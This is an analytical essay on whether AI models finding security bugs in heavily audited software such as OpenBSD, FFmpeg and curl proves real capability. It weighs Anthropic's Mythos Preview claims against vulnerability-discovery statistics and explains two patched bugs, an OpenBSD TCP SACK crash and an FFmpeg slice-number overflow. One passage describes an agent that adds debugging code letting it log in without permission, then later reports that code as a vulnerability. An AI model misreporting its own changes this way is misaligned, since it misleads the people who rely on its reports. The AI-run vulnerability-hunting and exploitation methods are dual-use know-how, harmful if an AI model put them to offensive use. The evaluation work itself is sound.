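# Finding bugs in heavily audited code as a test of AI capability

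## The claim that bugs left in audited code are hard to find

Companies that build large language models have begun to judge the models partly by the security bugs the models find in real software. They often choose programs that people and tools have already searched many times: the operating systems OpenBSD and FreeBSD, the video library FFmpeg, the Firefox browser, and curl, a program and code library that transfers data over the internet. The reasoning is that a bug missed by all those searches must be hard to find, so a model that finds it must be good at finding bugs.

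Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made this claim most directly on 7 April 2026, the day it announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to selected partners. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave four reasons for concentrating on memory bugs, which are errors that make a program read or write memory it should not touch. Three are practical: critical software is mostly in C and C++, which permit such errors; tools can confirm a memory bug easily; and the team had long experience with them. Their other reason is that finding these bugs is "a good test of capabilities", because people audit the programs so often that almost all the trivial bugs have gone, and what remains is "almost by definition, the kind of bug that is challenging to find".

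Two months earlier, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues had reported that an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software, including projects that had already undergone millions of hours of automated testing. That post mentioned the long testing as background. By April, Mythos Preview scored near the ceiling of most of Anthropic's existing security benchmarks, so the team needed a harder test and treated long prior testing as a sign that the remaining bugs were hard to find.

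But "almost by definition" is too strong. The definition implies only that nobody had found the bug, reported it and seen it fixed, which could be because the bug was hard to find or because that code had been neglected.

### The vocabulary

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to break a security guarantee, such as the rule that one user cannot read another's files. Distinguishing vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs takes judgement. In November 2026 an Anthropic scanning service sent the curl project 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that he and curl's other maintainers accepted five of them and classified 36 as "just bugs".

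Precision is the share of reported bugs that are real. By Stenberg's figures, it was 11% if only vulnerabilities count and 91% if any genuine bug does. Recall is the share of a program's bugs that a search finds. Nobody can calculate recall for a real program because nobody knows how many bugs it contains, and much of the disagreement about audited code stems from this uncertainty.

*Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) defines zero-day vulnerabilities as flaws unknown to the software's maintainers. A known vulnerability, or n-day, is one that someone has already reported or fixed. Anthropic's team prefers to test models on zero-days because a model may remember a known vulnerability from its training data.

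The oldest way to search code for bugs is a manual audit, in which a person reads it. Static analysers examine source code without running it and flag suspicious patterns. Fuzzing means running a program on very many generated inputs and watching for crashes. AddressSanitizer detects illegal memory accesses while a program runs, including those that cause no crash. Researchers can also use it to check a model's bug report quickly, by seeing whether the illegal access happens.

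Logic bugs have no such check. The program does the wrong thing without crashing, such as letting someone in without a password, so fuzzers mostly miss these bugs. "Heavily fuzzed" code has therefore been searched for only some kinds of bug. This is a large limitation for curl, where Stenberg estimates that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented just 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in 2026.

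A scaffold is the set of prompts, tools and filtering steps around a model. Carlini and colleagues used a simple one for Mythos Preview. A container with no internet connection holds the program and its source code. The model ranks each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. Many copies of the model then work on different files, starting with the highest ranked. Their prompt essentially asks them to find a vulnerability. Each copy reads code, runs the program to test its guesses, and either writes a report or concludes that there is no bug. A final copy checks each report to judge whether the bug is real and matters to more than a handful of users.

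A campaign is all the runs on one target, including those that found nothing. Quoting the cost of one run without the cost of its campaign can be very misleading. The run that found the best-known OpenBSD bug cost under $50, while the full campaign of a thousand runs cost under $20,000.

### Audited code and hardened systems

Finding a vulnerability is only part of an attack. The attacker also needs an exploit, an input or program that turns the flaw into something useful such as control of the machine. In the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview found a number of memory bugs, many of which an attacker could trigger over a network. After several thousand scans it still had no working remote attack, because the kernel's layered defences stood in the way. (It did produce attacks for a user who already has an account on the machine.)

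Defences of this sort harden a system, whereas audited code is code that people, fuzzers, static analysers or AI tools have already searched many times. The usual example of audited code is curl. An example of a hardened system is V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes V8's sandbox, which isolates the memory where a web page's objects live, so that a bug in V8 does not give an attacker a foothold deeper in the browser. The sandbox does not remove the bug, which can still be found.

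Writers often use "hardened" for both heavily audited code and defended networks, which causes confusion. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, from April 2026, reports a finding by the UK government's AI Security Institute that Mythos Preview could not reliably carry out autonomous attacks on hardened networks. That finding has no bearing on how well the model finds bugs in heavily audited code.

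The quantitative evidence for Mythos Preview is also much better on writing exploits than on finding bugs, which is the ability that the argument from audited code is about. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit-writing, and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend. For finding vulnerabilities in source code, the reviewers knew of no benchmark that still had room for higher scores, and they called the size of the practical advance unclear. Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, describe the April search for zero-days as a qualitative evaluation and say that they would ideally have precise quantitative benchmarks.

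### Four steps

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Earlier searchers covered all of the code.
2. Their searches removed the easy bugs.
3. Bugs that were hard for those searchers are also hard for a language model.
4. A model that finds such bugs shows a capability of its own, and the result does not come mainly from its scaffold or from the money spent.

Each of these can fail separately, and Anthropic's own examples from February already put some pressure on the first three.

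Coverage is the easiest to doubt, because a project can be fuzzed for years and still contain lines that hardly anyone has tested. One of the February finds was in OpenSC, a utility for smart cards. Opus 4.6 tried fuzzing and then general reading without success, so it searched for function calls that often cause trouble. It found a place where the code joins several strings in a row using a C function that never checks whether the result fits. This is one of the best-known danger signs in C, but the program reaches that line only after many preconditions hold, and existing fuzzers had seldom tested it.

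Human attention is even more uneven. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, Thomas and Erin Ptacek (2026) argue that a scarcity of expert attention has protected software, in addition to its engineered defences. The best researchers would learn the memory layout of font libraries because fonts helped them break into browsers, which were valuable, high-status targets, but they didn't bother with duller software. Carlini and colleagues come close to conceding the same point in April when they discuss a FreeBSD bug that had been in the code for 17 years. They conclude that a model can check every important file, including those that people skip because they assume that "obviously someone would have checked that before". This may well be right, but it is in tension with the claim that bugs left in audited code are hard to find "almost by definition", since a bug's age is little evidence of its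 difficulty if nobody looked for it.

The record is mixed on whether audits remove easy bugs. In GhostScript, a program that processes PostScript and PDF files, an easy bug survived the fix of a similar one. Opus 4.6 noticed an earlier security fix in the project's change history, checked other places that called the same function, and found one that still had the flaw. Someone had already understood this kind of mistake well enough to fix it once, and that fix showed what to look for elsewhere. Programs also keep changing, so an audit covers only a past version. Stenberg counted over 300 merged changes to curl in just over three weeks of autumn 2026, and he acknowledges that some merges introduce new bugs.

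Still, Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the best-known sceptical account of the model, contains good testimony that repeated searching makes the remaining bugs harder to find. He writes that the first AI tools the project ran had "many more and easier bugs to find", and that finding new ones slowly gets harder as the maintainers fix the old ones.

The third step, from hard for earlier methods to hard for a model, looks the weakest. The code of CGIF, a library for GIF images, relied on compressed data never taking more space than the original. GIF compression builds a fixed-size table of repeated patterns. An input that fills the table forces the compressor to insert extra "clear" markers, which make the output larger than the input, so the program writes past the end of its buffer. According to Carlini and colleagues, tests that executed every line and took every branch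 could still have missed this, because the failure requires one very specific sequence of operations. A fuzzer has to hit that sequence by chance, but a reader who understands the compression method can work it out.

Language models are trained on text about the compression method and many other subjects. Stenberg says that AI analysers, unlike older tools, can compare a comment with the code beneath it, check code against a network protocol's specification, spot misuse of another project's library, and cover platforms on which the project cannot run its usual analysers. The Ptaceks add that a model already knows the published catalogue of bug types and never gets bored. Surviving years of fuzzing is therefore weak evidence that a bug is hard for a model to find. Surviving years of reading by experts would be much stronger evidence, since experts also understand compression and protocols,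 but only if we know that they read that particular file.

It is unclear how much of the recent rise in discovered vulnerabilities is due to better models and how much to larger searches. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organisations and found them 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Mythos Preview reached its first users. But Anthropic had also offered as much as $100 million in usage credits, and the reviewers point out that earlier models might have found the same vulnerabilities if someone had paid for a search on that scale. The method works better with more attempts. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic ran an almost identical loop with Opus 4.6, which the Ptaceks compare to getting many pulls on a slot machine.

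The best reply in Anthropic's material is a comparison that gives each model the same number of attempts. Carlini and colleagues ran models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects, all of them in a public programme of continuous fuzzing, and graded the worst crash on a five-tier scale. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached the lowest tier in 150 to 175 cases, the second about 100 times, and the third once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two lowest tiers, a handful in the next two, and ten at the top tier, which means full control over what the program executes. More attempts cannot explain that gap, although more computation per attempt might explain some of it. Mythos Preview led by a factor of between two and four in the lower tiers, where most of the work is finding a bug, depending on how one reads the counts. The older models caused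 no crashes at the top tier, which depends on exploitation.

### Who holds what

Anthropic's red team, which probes its models for dangerous abilities, sees the April finds as evidence of a substantial leap in capability. It considers them impressive because the code had already been audited.

AISLE, which runs its own AI system for finding vulnerabilities, disputes how much credit the model deserves. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (April 2026), AISLE's founder, Fort, divides the work into scanning a large codebase, detecting the flaw in the right piece of code, sorting true reports from false ones, patching, and possibly exploitation. He argues that the surrounding system matters more than the model, citing tests in which small, cheap models recovered much of Anthropic's published analysis. Those models received the vulnerable function directly, often with hints, and Fort acknowledges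 that their results are an upper bound on what they would manage in an unaided search. His tests are therefore evidence about detection but not about scanning a whole codebase. Anthropic and AISLE both have products to sell, and each attributes the hard part of the work to its own product.

Stenberg objects instead that he saw no significant advance in Mythos Preview over the AI tools the curl project had already used. Its scan of curl found one low-severity vulnerability, and he attributed the excitement mainly to marketing. In the same post, though, he calls AI analysers significantly better than any traditional ones.

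Defenders of Mythos Preview answer that curl is an unrepresentative target. It is far smaller than a browser or an operating system, it offers attackers fewer ways in, and several AI tools had already checked it. Epoch AI calls it perhaps one of the hardest discovery tasks the model is known to have been given, and Stenberg himself acknowledges that the model may do better elsewhere. Curl also still had bugs to find. In October, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the next release would fix 22 more, one of them with the project's second-highest severity rating. Some may have entered the code over the summer, but probably not all of them did.

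Anthropic's argument and this defence both rely on the code having been heavily audited, which makes finding a bug impressive and finding almost none excusable. These claims are consistent, because someone can fail a very hard exam and still be capable, though passing it is strong evidence of ability. But the comparison holds only if the remaining bugs are hard for the AI being tested to find, and a long history of audits cannot establish that by itself.

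## What repeated searching leaves behind: OpenBSD before AI

The idea that audits leave the hard bugs behind is older than language models. In *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, a message to the security mailing list Bugtraq, Christey (2006) suggested judging a program by how extensively it had been audited, by whom, and how complex its vulnerabilities were. He thought the recent holes in Sendmail, a mail server with a long history of security holes, were complex and not immediately obvious. Cowan (2006) replied on the same list that a program's past record predicts its future security very well, because security changes only when something outside the code changes, such as a new maintainer taking over.

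That summer, Ozment and Schechter (2006) published figures on OpenBSD, the operating system in which Claude Mythos Preview would find its best-known bug twenty years later. Their paper, *Milk or Wine*, examined whether people found vulnerabilities in the same code less often as it aged. They chose OpenBSD because its developers had long put security first.

### Seven and a half years of OpenBSD

Ozment and Schechter followed OpenBSD's code through fifteen versions, from version 2.3, released in May 1998, to November 2005. Before version 2.2, OpenBSD's developers had already audited the code extensively for security and repaired numerous vulnerabilities without reporting them. The record therefore starts after an audit that presumably removed many of the easy bugs, though nobody knows how many.

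To build their list, they merged OpenBSD's own security page with four public databases and gave every vulnerability two dates. It "died" on the day of the first report or the first attempted repair, whichever came earlier. It was "born" in the release where the faulty code first appeared, which they found by reading back through older versions of the source code by hand, taking the earliest candidate when in doubt. This left 140 vulnerabilities, of which 87 (62%) were already present in version 2.3. They call these foundational. At least 61% of the lines in the last version were also unchanged since the first.

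Half of the foundational vulnerabilities that people eventually reported were still unreported 2.6 years after version 2.3 came out. The true median lifetime must be at least that long, because the calculation leaves out any vulnerabilities that nobody had found by the end of 2005.

Reports of foundational vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and the 95% confidence intervals (43 to 73 and 18 to 38) do not overlap. A Laplace test, which checks whether the gaps between successive events are getting longer, showed a statistically significant decline in the discovery rate by the end of the sixth year. Most of the drop was in clustered reports, those that came within 25 days of the previous one, which fell from 39 to 13. The number of longer gaps hardly changed.

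But Ozment and Schechter had no measure of how hard people were looking. Vulnerability reports do not record how many people examined the code, for how long, or how skilled they were, so the fall from 58 to 28 could mean that the bugs were running out or that the searchers had moved on to something else. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, give a reason to take the second explanation seriously. Using 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software, they found that the number of people committing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. Fixing vulnerabilities differs from finding them, but some of the same people probably do both.

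The counting rules also favour a decline. Ozment and Schechter counted closely related vulnerabilities found within a few days of each other as one, and did the same with bundles of fixes from outside suppliers, which they acknowledge may make the depletion look faster than it was. Ozment's earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, reported a faster depletion that began sooner, but he later added a note telling readers to use the 2006 trend instead because it rested on more data. The decline seems to have continued. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD record to 2020, added Firefox from 2011 to 2020, and concluded that both became less vulnerable with time, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code.

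The evidence from other systems is less encouraging. Rescorla (2004), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, tested whether finding and fixing vulnerabilities leaves noticeably fewer of them by fitting standard software reliability models to discovery dates from a public database. He found no convincing evidence that the rate of discovery was falling for three of his four operating systems, Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 and FreeBSD 4.0. The rate did fall for the fourth, Red Hat 6.2, but other factors could explain that. He estimated the half-life of vulnerabilities, the time searchers take to find half of them, at between 10 months and 3.5 years.

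Rescorla concluded that he could not exclude a constant rate, but he did not show that the rate is constant. His database was also unreliable on when vulnerabilities had entered the code, a fault that Ozment and Schechter tried to correct by dating the vulnerabilities by hand. Still, OpenBSD was a favourable case, chosen for its developers' attention to security, and even there the decline took years to become clear.

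### The selection argument

The discovery rate can fall even if the remaining bugs are no harder to find. In Rescorla's simplest model, the Goel-Okumoto model, searchers discover vulnerabilities at an expected rate of *Nbe*<sup>−*bt*</sup>, where *N* is the number of vulnerabilities at the start, *t* is time, and *b* is a constant that is the same for every vulnerability. All the vulnerabilities are equally easy to find, and the rate falls towards zero only because fewer are left.

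The surviving bugs will be harder to find than the original ones only if some bugs were harder to find than others to begin with. If a week of an auditor's time finds a particular bug with probability *p*, the bug survives that week with probability 1 − *p*. If the weeks are independent, it survives *T* weeks with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>. Suppose an auditor spends 50 weeks searching a program that has 100 easy bugs, each with *p* = 0.1, and 100 hard bugs, each with *p* = 0.001.

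| | Easy bugs (*p* = 0.1) | Hard bugs (*p* = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 |
| Expected to survive 50 units | 0.5 | 95.1 |
| Expected finds in the next unit | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Over 99% of the surviving bugs are of the hard kind. Each unit of search multiplies the easy group by 0.9 and the hard group by 0.999, so the share of hard bugs keeps rising, whatever the starting mixture. The same happens with other numbers, unless all the bugs are equally hard to find.

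This is the strongest version of Anthropic's claim about audited code, and it is valid for the bugs that remain. But developers cite the bugs that a model finds, and a search tends to find the easier ones first. Even in this idealised program, where the audit has been thorough and the selection very strong, easy bugs that earlier searchers happened to miss make up about 0.5% of the survivors but about 35% of what the same method is expected to find in the next unit (bottom row of the table).

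### How much bugs differ

The argument depends on *p* varying a lot. There is decent evidence that it does, though most of the evidence comes from software failures in ordinary use and from fuzzing, and little from people reading code.

The classic source is a 1984 paper by Adams in IBM's research journal. Adams asked whether customers should install fixes for defects that had not yet caused them any trouble. Ordinary use is also a kind of search, since people find defects by running into them. Adams modelled it as a random process in which each defect causes problems at its own characteristic rate. He found that most of the benefit of preventive fixing came from a relatively small number of high-rate defects, which people discovered early in the software's life. Once code had seen some hundreds of months of use, the typical customer did better to fix most of the remaining defects only after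 they caused a problem.

Adams's defects were mostly not vulnerabilities, and no one was hunting for them. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *What do we know about software reliability?* also points out that Adams's data set is tiny. It is, however, one of the few public data sets that record how much people used the software. IBM had those figures because it charged by machine usage.

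Other measurements show the same shape as his. *Software reliability* reports an experiment that ran software repeatedly on independently generated inputs. It found that the failure rates of individual errors varied widely enough to invalidate many of the reliability models then in use. As the experimenters corrected one error after another, the logarithm of the overall failure rate fell in nearly a straight line, so each correction cut the rate by roughly the same percentage, and therefore by a smaller absolute amount than the one before. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) starts from the same pattern, which people had observed in practice at Siemens.

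OpenBSD's record also hints that easier bugs are found first. Ozment and Schechter tried seven reliability models on the foundational vulnerabilities, and only Musa's logarithmic model fitted acceptably. In that model, each discovery lowers the rate of future discoveries by less than the one before, as expected if easier bugs are found first. Exponential models, which assume every bug is equally easy to find, did not fit. The fitted rate fell from about one report every 20 days to one every 42 days. This is weak evidence, because a change in the number of people searching could have a similar effect on the rate.

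The best evidence for vulnerabilities comes from fuzzing, where researchers can measure the effort exactly. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) used more than four years of processor time to run two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost three hundred open-source programs. To study vulnerabilities, they used a Google test suite of 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability, and repeated every experiment 20 times. Each doubling of computing power added roughly the same small number of new vulnerabilities. A straight line against the logarithm of the number of machines explained over 97% of the variation. Finding one more vulnerability in the same time therefore requires multiplying the number of machines, but finding the same vulnerabilities in half the time requires only twice as many.

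They illustrate this with a hypothetical case in which Google's fuzzers have stopped finding new bugs on 25,000 machines. Google then runs them on 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. By their law, an attacker who runs the same fuzzers on 250 million machines for a month should expect to find at most five more.

Böhme and Falk explain this with the formula from the table, rewritten to count the bugs found instead of those that survive. The expected number of bugs that *n* random inputs reveal is the sum, over all the bugs, of 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. In their simulation, the probabilities are spread evenly over 32 successive halvings, so some bugs are billions of times rarer than others. With a thousand bugs, each doubling of the search then reveals about 31 more, however long the search has already run. They note that the law would fail if all the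 bugs were equally likely to turn up. The straight lines in their data are therefore evidence that real bugs differ by many orders of magnitude in how hard they are for a fuzzer to find.

Böhme and Falk only estimated the results for millions of machines, by rescaling the timings of ordinary runs and assuming that twice the machines generate twice the inputs with no overhead. Their formula also describes a fuzzer that learns nothing as it runs, which is simpler than either of the two they tested. A further important restriction is that the law holds only for more of the same fuzzer.

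Evidence on how long vulnerabilities last is less favourable to the selection argument. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) linked 5,914 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects to the changes that fixed them. They estimated when each vulnerability entered the code by averaging the dates when programmers had last changed the lines around the fix. On 1,171 vulnerabilities with known origins, this method overestimated the average lifetime by 117 days. Estimates for single vulnerabilities were often wrong by years, so they used only averages over 20 or more vulnerabilities.

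They found a mean lifetime of about four years and a median of about three. The mean varied widely by project, from about two years for Chromium, the open-source basis of the Chrome browser, to three for FFmpeg and seven for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. About 6% of the vulnerabilities had lasted more than eleven years. Bugs that old are therefore uncommon, but not as extraordinary as they can sound in an announcement.

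Vulnerability lifetimes closely followed an exponential curve for 94% of the data. Such a curve results if every vulnerability has the same constant chance of being discovered each day, no matter how long it has already survived. If that fully explained the data, a vulnerability that had lasted ten years would be no harder to find than one added last week.

This explanation is probably incomplete. Alexopoulos and colleagues could include only vulnerabilities that someone had found and fixed, so the hardest ones are missing from the sample. A bug also can't be older than the program that contains it, which cuts off the longest lifetimes. Both effects would shrink the long tail we would expect if bugs varied widely in difficulty. A lifetime in days is also a poor substitute for *T*, which measures the amount of searching. The curve suggests that a bug's calendar age alone is a weak indicator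 of how hard it is to find.

Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that, in heavily fuzzed code, the introduction of fuzzers did not significantly reduce the lifetimes of memory-related vulnerabilities. This may be partly an artefact, since a new tool also finds old bugs, which raises the average age of the bugs that get fixed. The team asks for more research before anyone draws conclusions about fuzzers.

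### Unsearched files and new code

In the worked example, every bug went through the same 50 units of search, but no real audit is that even. Rescorla assumed that different researchers probe different parts of a program, and some parts may get no attention.

Suppose nobody ever looked at a fifth of the files, and those files hold 20 of the easy bugs and 20 of the hard ones. After 50 units of search on everything else, about 20 easy bugs and 96 hard ones remain, so over 80% of the remaining bugs are hard. But a searcher who now covers every file should expect to find two easy bugs and only 0.1 hard ones in the first unit, so around 95% of the first finds are easy bugs from the neglected files. Even a modest gap in coverage can therefore make an early find evidence that the searcher looked where others hadn't, rather than evidence that it can find hard bugs.

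It is hard to know how unevenly people searched OpenBSD, but the study gives some signs. The code added in version 2.4 had 33 reported vulnerabilities per million lines, against 8.6 for the foundational code. That release introduced OpenSSL and a program for exchanging encryption keys, and Ozment and Schechter suspect that such security code attracted extra attention from people hunting for vulnerabilities. If so, less interesting code received less attention. However, the figure for version 2.4 is based on only 14 vulnerabilities, so it is weak evidence.

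New code, which earlier audits could not have covered, causes a similar problem. In OpenBSD, 53 of the 140 vulnerabilities entered the code after the first version in the study. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, a large empirical study, found that developers with a high workload make most of the changes that contribute to vulnerabilities, often during routine maintenance. In the worked example, if ten new easy bugs were added after the 50 units, hard bugs would make up 90% of the total, but most of the next bugs found would be the new ones.

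Both problems can be addressed, at least in principle, because version histories show when a line last changed and fuzzing tools record which lines they have executed. Someone claiming that a bug was hard to find can check whether the code was old and whether earlier tools had reached it. It is much harder to find out whether a person read a given file, and how carefully.

### A second search method

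A more serious problem is that *p* depends on the search method as well as the bug. Cornelius Aschermann raised this objection when Böhme and Falk asked security researchers on Twitter about their results. He said that the difficulty of an individual bug is not fixed, and that a better fuzzer can reduce the effort of finding it by orders of magnitude. His example was a fuzzer that uses the grammar of the input format to reach more of the program with a fraction of the computing. The CGIF bug is a similar case, because it is hard for a fuzzer to find but not for a reader who understands GIF compression.

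Suppose the worked example includes a second method, whose detection probabilities for the same 200 bugs are unrelated to the first method's. For the second method, half of the bugs in each group have a probability of 0.1 and the other half 0.001. After the first method has searched for 50 units, as before, about 96 bugs remain.

Nearly all of those 96 bugs are hard for the first method to find. Their average probability of detection has dropped from about 0.05 to 0.0015, so another unit of search should find only 0.15 of a bug. For the second method, only the number of bugs has changed. Half of the remaining bugs still have a probability of 0.1, so its first unit of search should find almost five. That makes it look 33 times as good as the first method. With 50 units of search, it would find about 50 of the 96, or 52%, the same share it would have found in a program that nobody had searched.

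But the two methods are equally good by construction. On a fresh program, each would find about 104 of the 200 bugs in 50 units. The second looks far better only because it came second. If the order were reversed, the first would look 33 times better. So when a new method suddenly finds many bugs in heavily audited code, this shows that it differs from the methods used before, but not that it is stronger.

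This is an extreme case, because real methods are unlikely to be entirely unrelated. A bug that requires a long chain of unusual conditions is hard for a fuzzer, an auditor or a language model to find. People have long disagreed about how much the difficulties overlap. In June 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon objected to Rescorla's paper because, in his long experience, the bugs he found were very much the ones that other people were likely to find. Rescorla (2004) replied, in an email thread also titled *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, that independent rediscovery was an open question that had not had enough study. Rescorla's paper had assumed that every undiscovered vulnerability was equally likely to be found next, which leaves no room for selection.

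If Simon is right about human searchers, a bug that many good auditors have missed is likely to be hard for the next auditor too, but not necessarily for a tool that works differently. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* makes a related point about OpenSSL, where a decade of continuous automated analysis keeps producing new finds. It argues that the current tools are the limit, rather than a shortage of bugs. AISLE has a commercial interest in this view, but the record of fuzzing is at least consistent with it. Böhme and Falk advise anyone who has stopped finding bugs to build a smarter fuzzer, because buying more machines will hardly help.

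### A theorem about one method

Surviving bugs are thus "harder by definition" only under strict conditions. If the code stays the same, every part of it is searched equally, and the bugs differ in difficulty, then those that survive are on average harder for the method that did the searching. Any single survivor could still be an easy bug that was missed by chance.

There is strong evidence that bugs differ enormously in how hard they are to find by fuzzing or through failures in everyday use, but the evidence for human auditors is indirect. OpenBSD's discovery rate may have fallen because the remaining bugs were harder to find, but it could also have fallen because there were fewer bugs left, all equally easy to find, or because the people looking lost interest.

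The selection argument has been neither proved nor established empirically for a new kind of searcher. It depends on how closely a bug's difficulty for, say, fuzzers matches its difficulty for language models, which none of these studies measured. The match would probably be closest between tools of the same kind, so the argument should be most reliable for a program that several AI tools have already scanned, as they had curl before Mythos Preview reached it, and least reliable for one that only fuzzers have searched.

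## Claude Mythos Preview on OpenBSD and FFmpeg

In the weeks before its announcement, Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD's networking code and a 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg's video decoder. These are Anthropic's best-known examples of bugs that survived in audited code. Carlini and colleagues explain both in enough detail for an outsider to judge how hard they were to find. Few of the model's other discoveries can be judged this way, because over 99% of the bugs it found were still unpatched, and therefore secret, when the team wrote.

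### The search

Both searches used the scaffold that Anthropic had already used with Opus 4.6. Each agent, a copy of the model that can run commands and see the results, starts from a different file, mainly so that the agents don't report the same bug hundreds of times. A final agent filters the reports. In the model's ranking of the files, a file rated 1 might only define constants, while a file rated 5 might parse data straight from the internet or check passwords.

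Nicholas Carlini described an earlier version of the scaffold in *AI Finds Vulns You Can't With Nicholas Carlini* (2026), a March episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever. An agent's assigned file is only a starting point, and the agent may find a bug elsewhere. In that earlier version, Carlini discarded the files ranked 1 and 2, so code the model considered uninteresting got no agent of its own. A model-run search can therefore neglect files too, though probably fewer than people do, and different ones.

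The filtering agent handles an unusual kind of false report. Early in a session, an agent adds debugging code that lets it log in without permission. Later, after its record of the session has been condensed several times, it finds this code and reports it as a vulnerability. A separate agent working on a clean copy of the program can easily see that the report is wrong. AddressSanitizer means that memory bugs need less of this checking, and the team had seen no false positives in FFmpeg.

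Anthropic says that the model found nearly all of its vulnerabilities "without any human steering". This is a fair description of the individual runs, but people chose the programs and decided which finds to write about.

### A contradiction in OpenBSD's TCP code

TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic, numbers every byte it sends, and the receiver acknowledges what has arrived. Originally, the receiver could acknowledge only an unbroken run of bytes from the start, so one lost packet could force the sender to resend everything after it. Selective acknowledgement (SACK), proposed in 1996, lets the receiver list separate ranges that have arrived. OpenBSD added it in 1998.

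When OpenBSD is the sender, its kernel keeps a list of "holes", the ranges it has sent but the other side has not acknowledged. If it has sent bytes 1 to 20 and the other side has acknowledged 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, there is one hole, from 11 to 14. When the other side acknowledges a new range, the kernel goes through the list and shrinks or deletes any holes it fills. If the range reveals a gap further on, the kernel then adds a new hole to the end of the list.

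Before doing any of this, the code checked that the end of the range was plausible, but it never checked the start. This is harmless by itself, because acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging bytes 1 to 10.

The second flaw is in the step that adds a hole. The code attaches the new hole to the last one on the list. If the same range has just deleted the only hole, the list is empty, and the kernel writes through a null pointer (an address that refers to nothing) and crashes. For this to happen, the range must start at or before the start of the hole, so that the hole is deleted, and after the highest byte acknowledged so far, so that the kernel tries to add a new one. No ordinary number can satisfy both conditions, because the hole lies below the highest acknowledged byte.

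TCP's byte numbers are 32 bits long and wrap around to zero after about 4.3 billion. OpenBSD compared two of them by subtracting one from the other and checking the sign of the result. This works if the numbers are less than 2<sup>31</sup> apart, as genuine ones always are. When they are further apart, the comparison behaves like hours on a clock face, where 8 is five hours before 1 and also five hours after 3. If the hole starts at 1 and the highest acknowledged byte is 3, a range starting at 8 passes both tests. The missing check on the range's start would have rejected it.

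The patch from OpenBSD (2026) adds that check and a test that the last hole exists. An older comment just below the second change describes the pointer to the last hole as "not NULL", so at least one programmer had considered this failure and decided it was impossible. The file was at revision 1.464, so developers had changed it hundreds of times, though not necessarily this part of it.

The bug is very hard for a fuzzer to find because it must set up a connection with a single hole and then pick a start value from a narrow band about two billion away. If the hole starts 1,000 bytes below the highest acknowledged byte, only about one in four million random start values satisfies both comparisons.

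It is harder to say how difficult the bug would be for a human reader to find. It combines a missing bounds check, an unguarded pointer and wrapping sequence numbers, all of which any experienced kernel programmer knows, but it takes skill to suspect that a condition that looks impossible can occur. An expert who set out to disprove the comment could probably have done it, but apparently nobody tried. The bug was in the code for most of the seven and a half years that Ozment and Schechter studied, and it went unreported for another two decades.

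The bug was the most serious in the campaign. It would have let an attacker repeatedly crash any OpenBSD machine that answers over TCP, without giving the attacker control of the machine or access to its data.

OpenBSD's one-line description of the bug is "TCP packets with invalid SACK options could crash the kernel". The developer bluhm (2026) announced the fix in *OpenBSD Errata* on 20 March, together with one for an unrelated library. Plura reports in *OpenBSD 7.9*, an article for the German technology site heise, that the project filed the patch as a "reliability fix". Plura doubts that the bug was as dramatic as Anthropic made it seem and thinks the crash has probably never happened in practice, but still calls the bug impressive. That seems about right. The bug is much more interesting as a puzzle than as a threat, although it is still a vulnerability, since a remote crash lets a stranger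 take a server offline.

### A reserved number in FFmpeg's video decoder

H.264, one of the most common video formats, divides each frame into slices and each slice into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. When FFmpeg smooths the edges between blocks, it sometimes needs the pixels of a neighbouring block, but only if that block is in the same slice. It checks this in a table that records which slice each position in the frame belongs to.

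Entries in this table are 16 bits long, so they can hold numbers up to 65,535. FFmpeg fills the empty table with that number as a sentinel, a reserved value meaning that the position doesn't belong to any slice yet. The counter that numbers the slices is 32 bits long, and FFmpeg sets no limit on it.

FFmpeg's decoder uses the number 65,535 as a sentinel to mark positions that belong to no slice. Real video has a handful of slices per frame, so no slice gets that number. But in a frame with 65,536 slices, counted from zero, the last one is number 65,535. The decoder then treats an unowned position beside the frame as a neighbour in the same slice and writes outside its memory. The sentinel dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned the flaw into a vulnerability.

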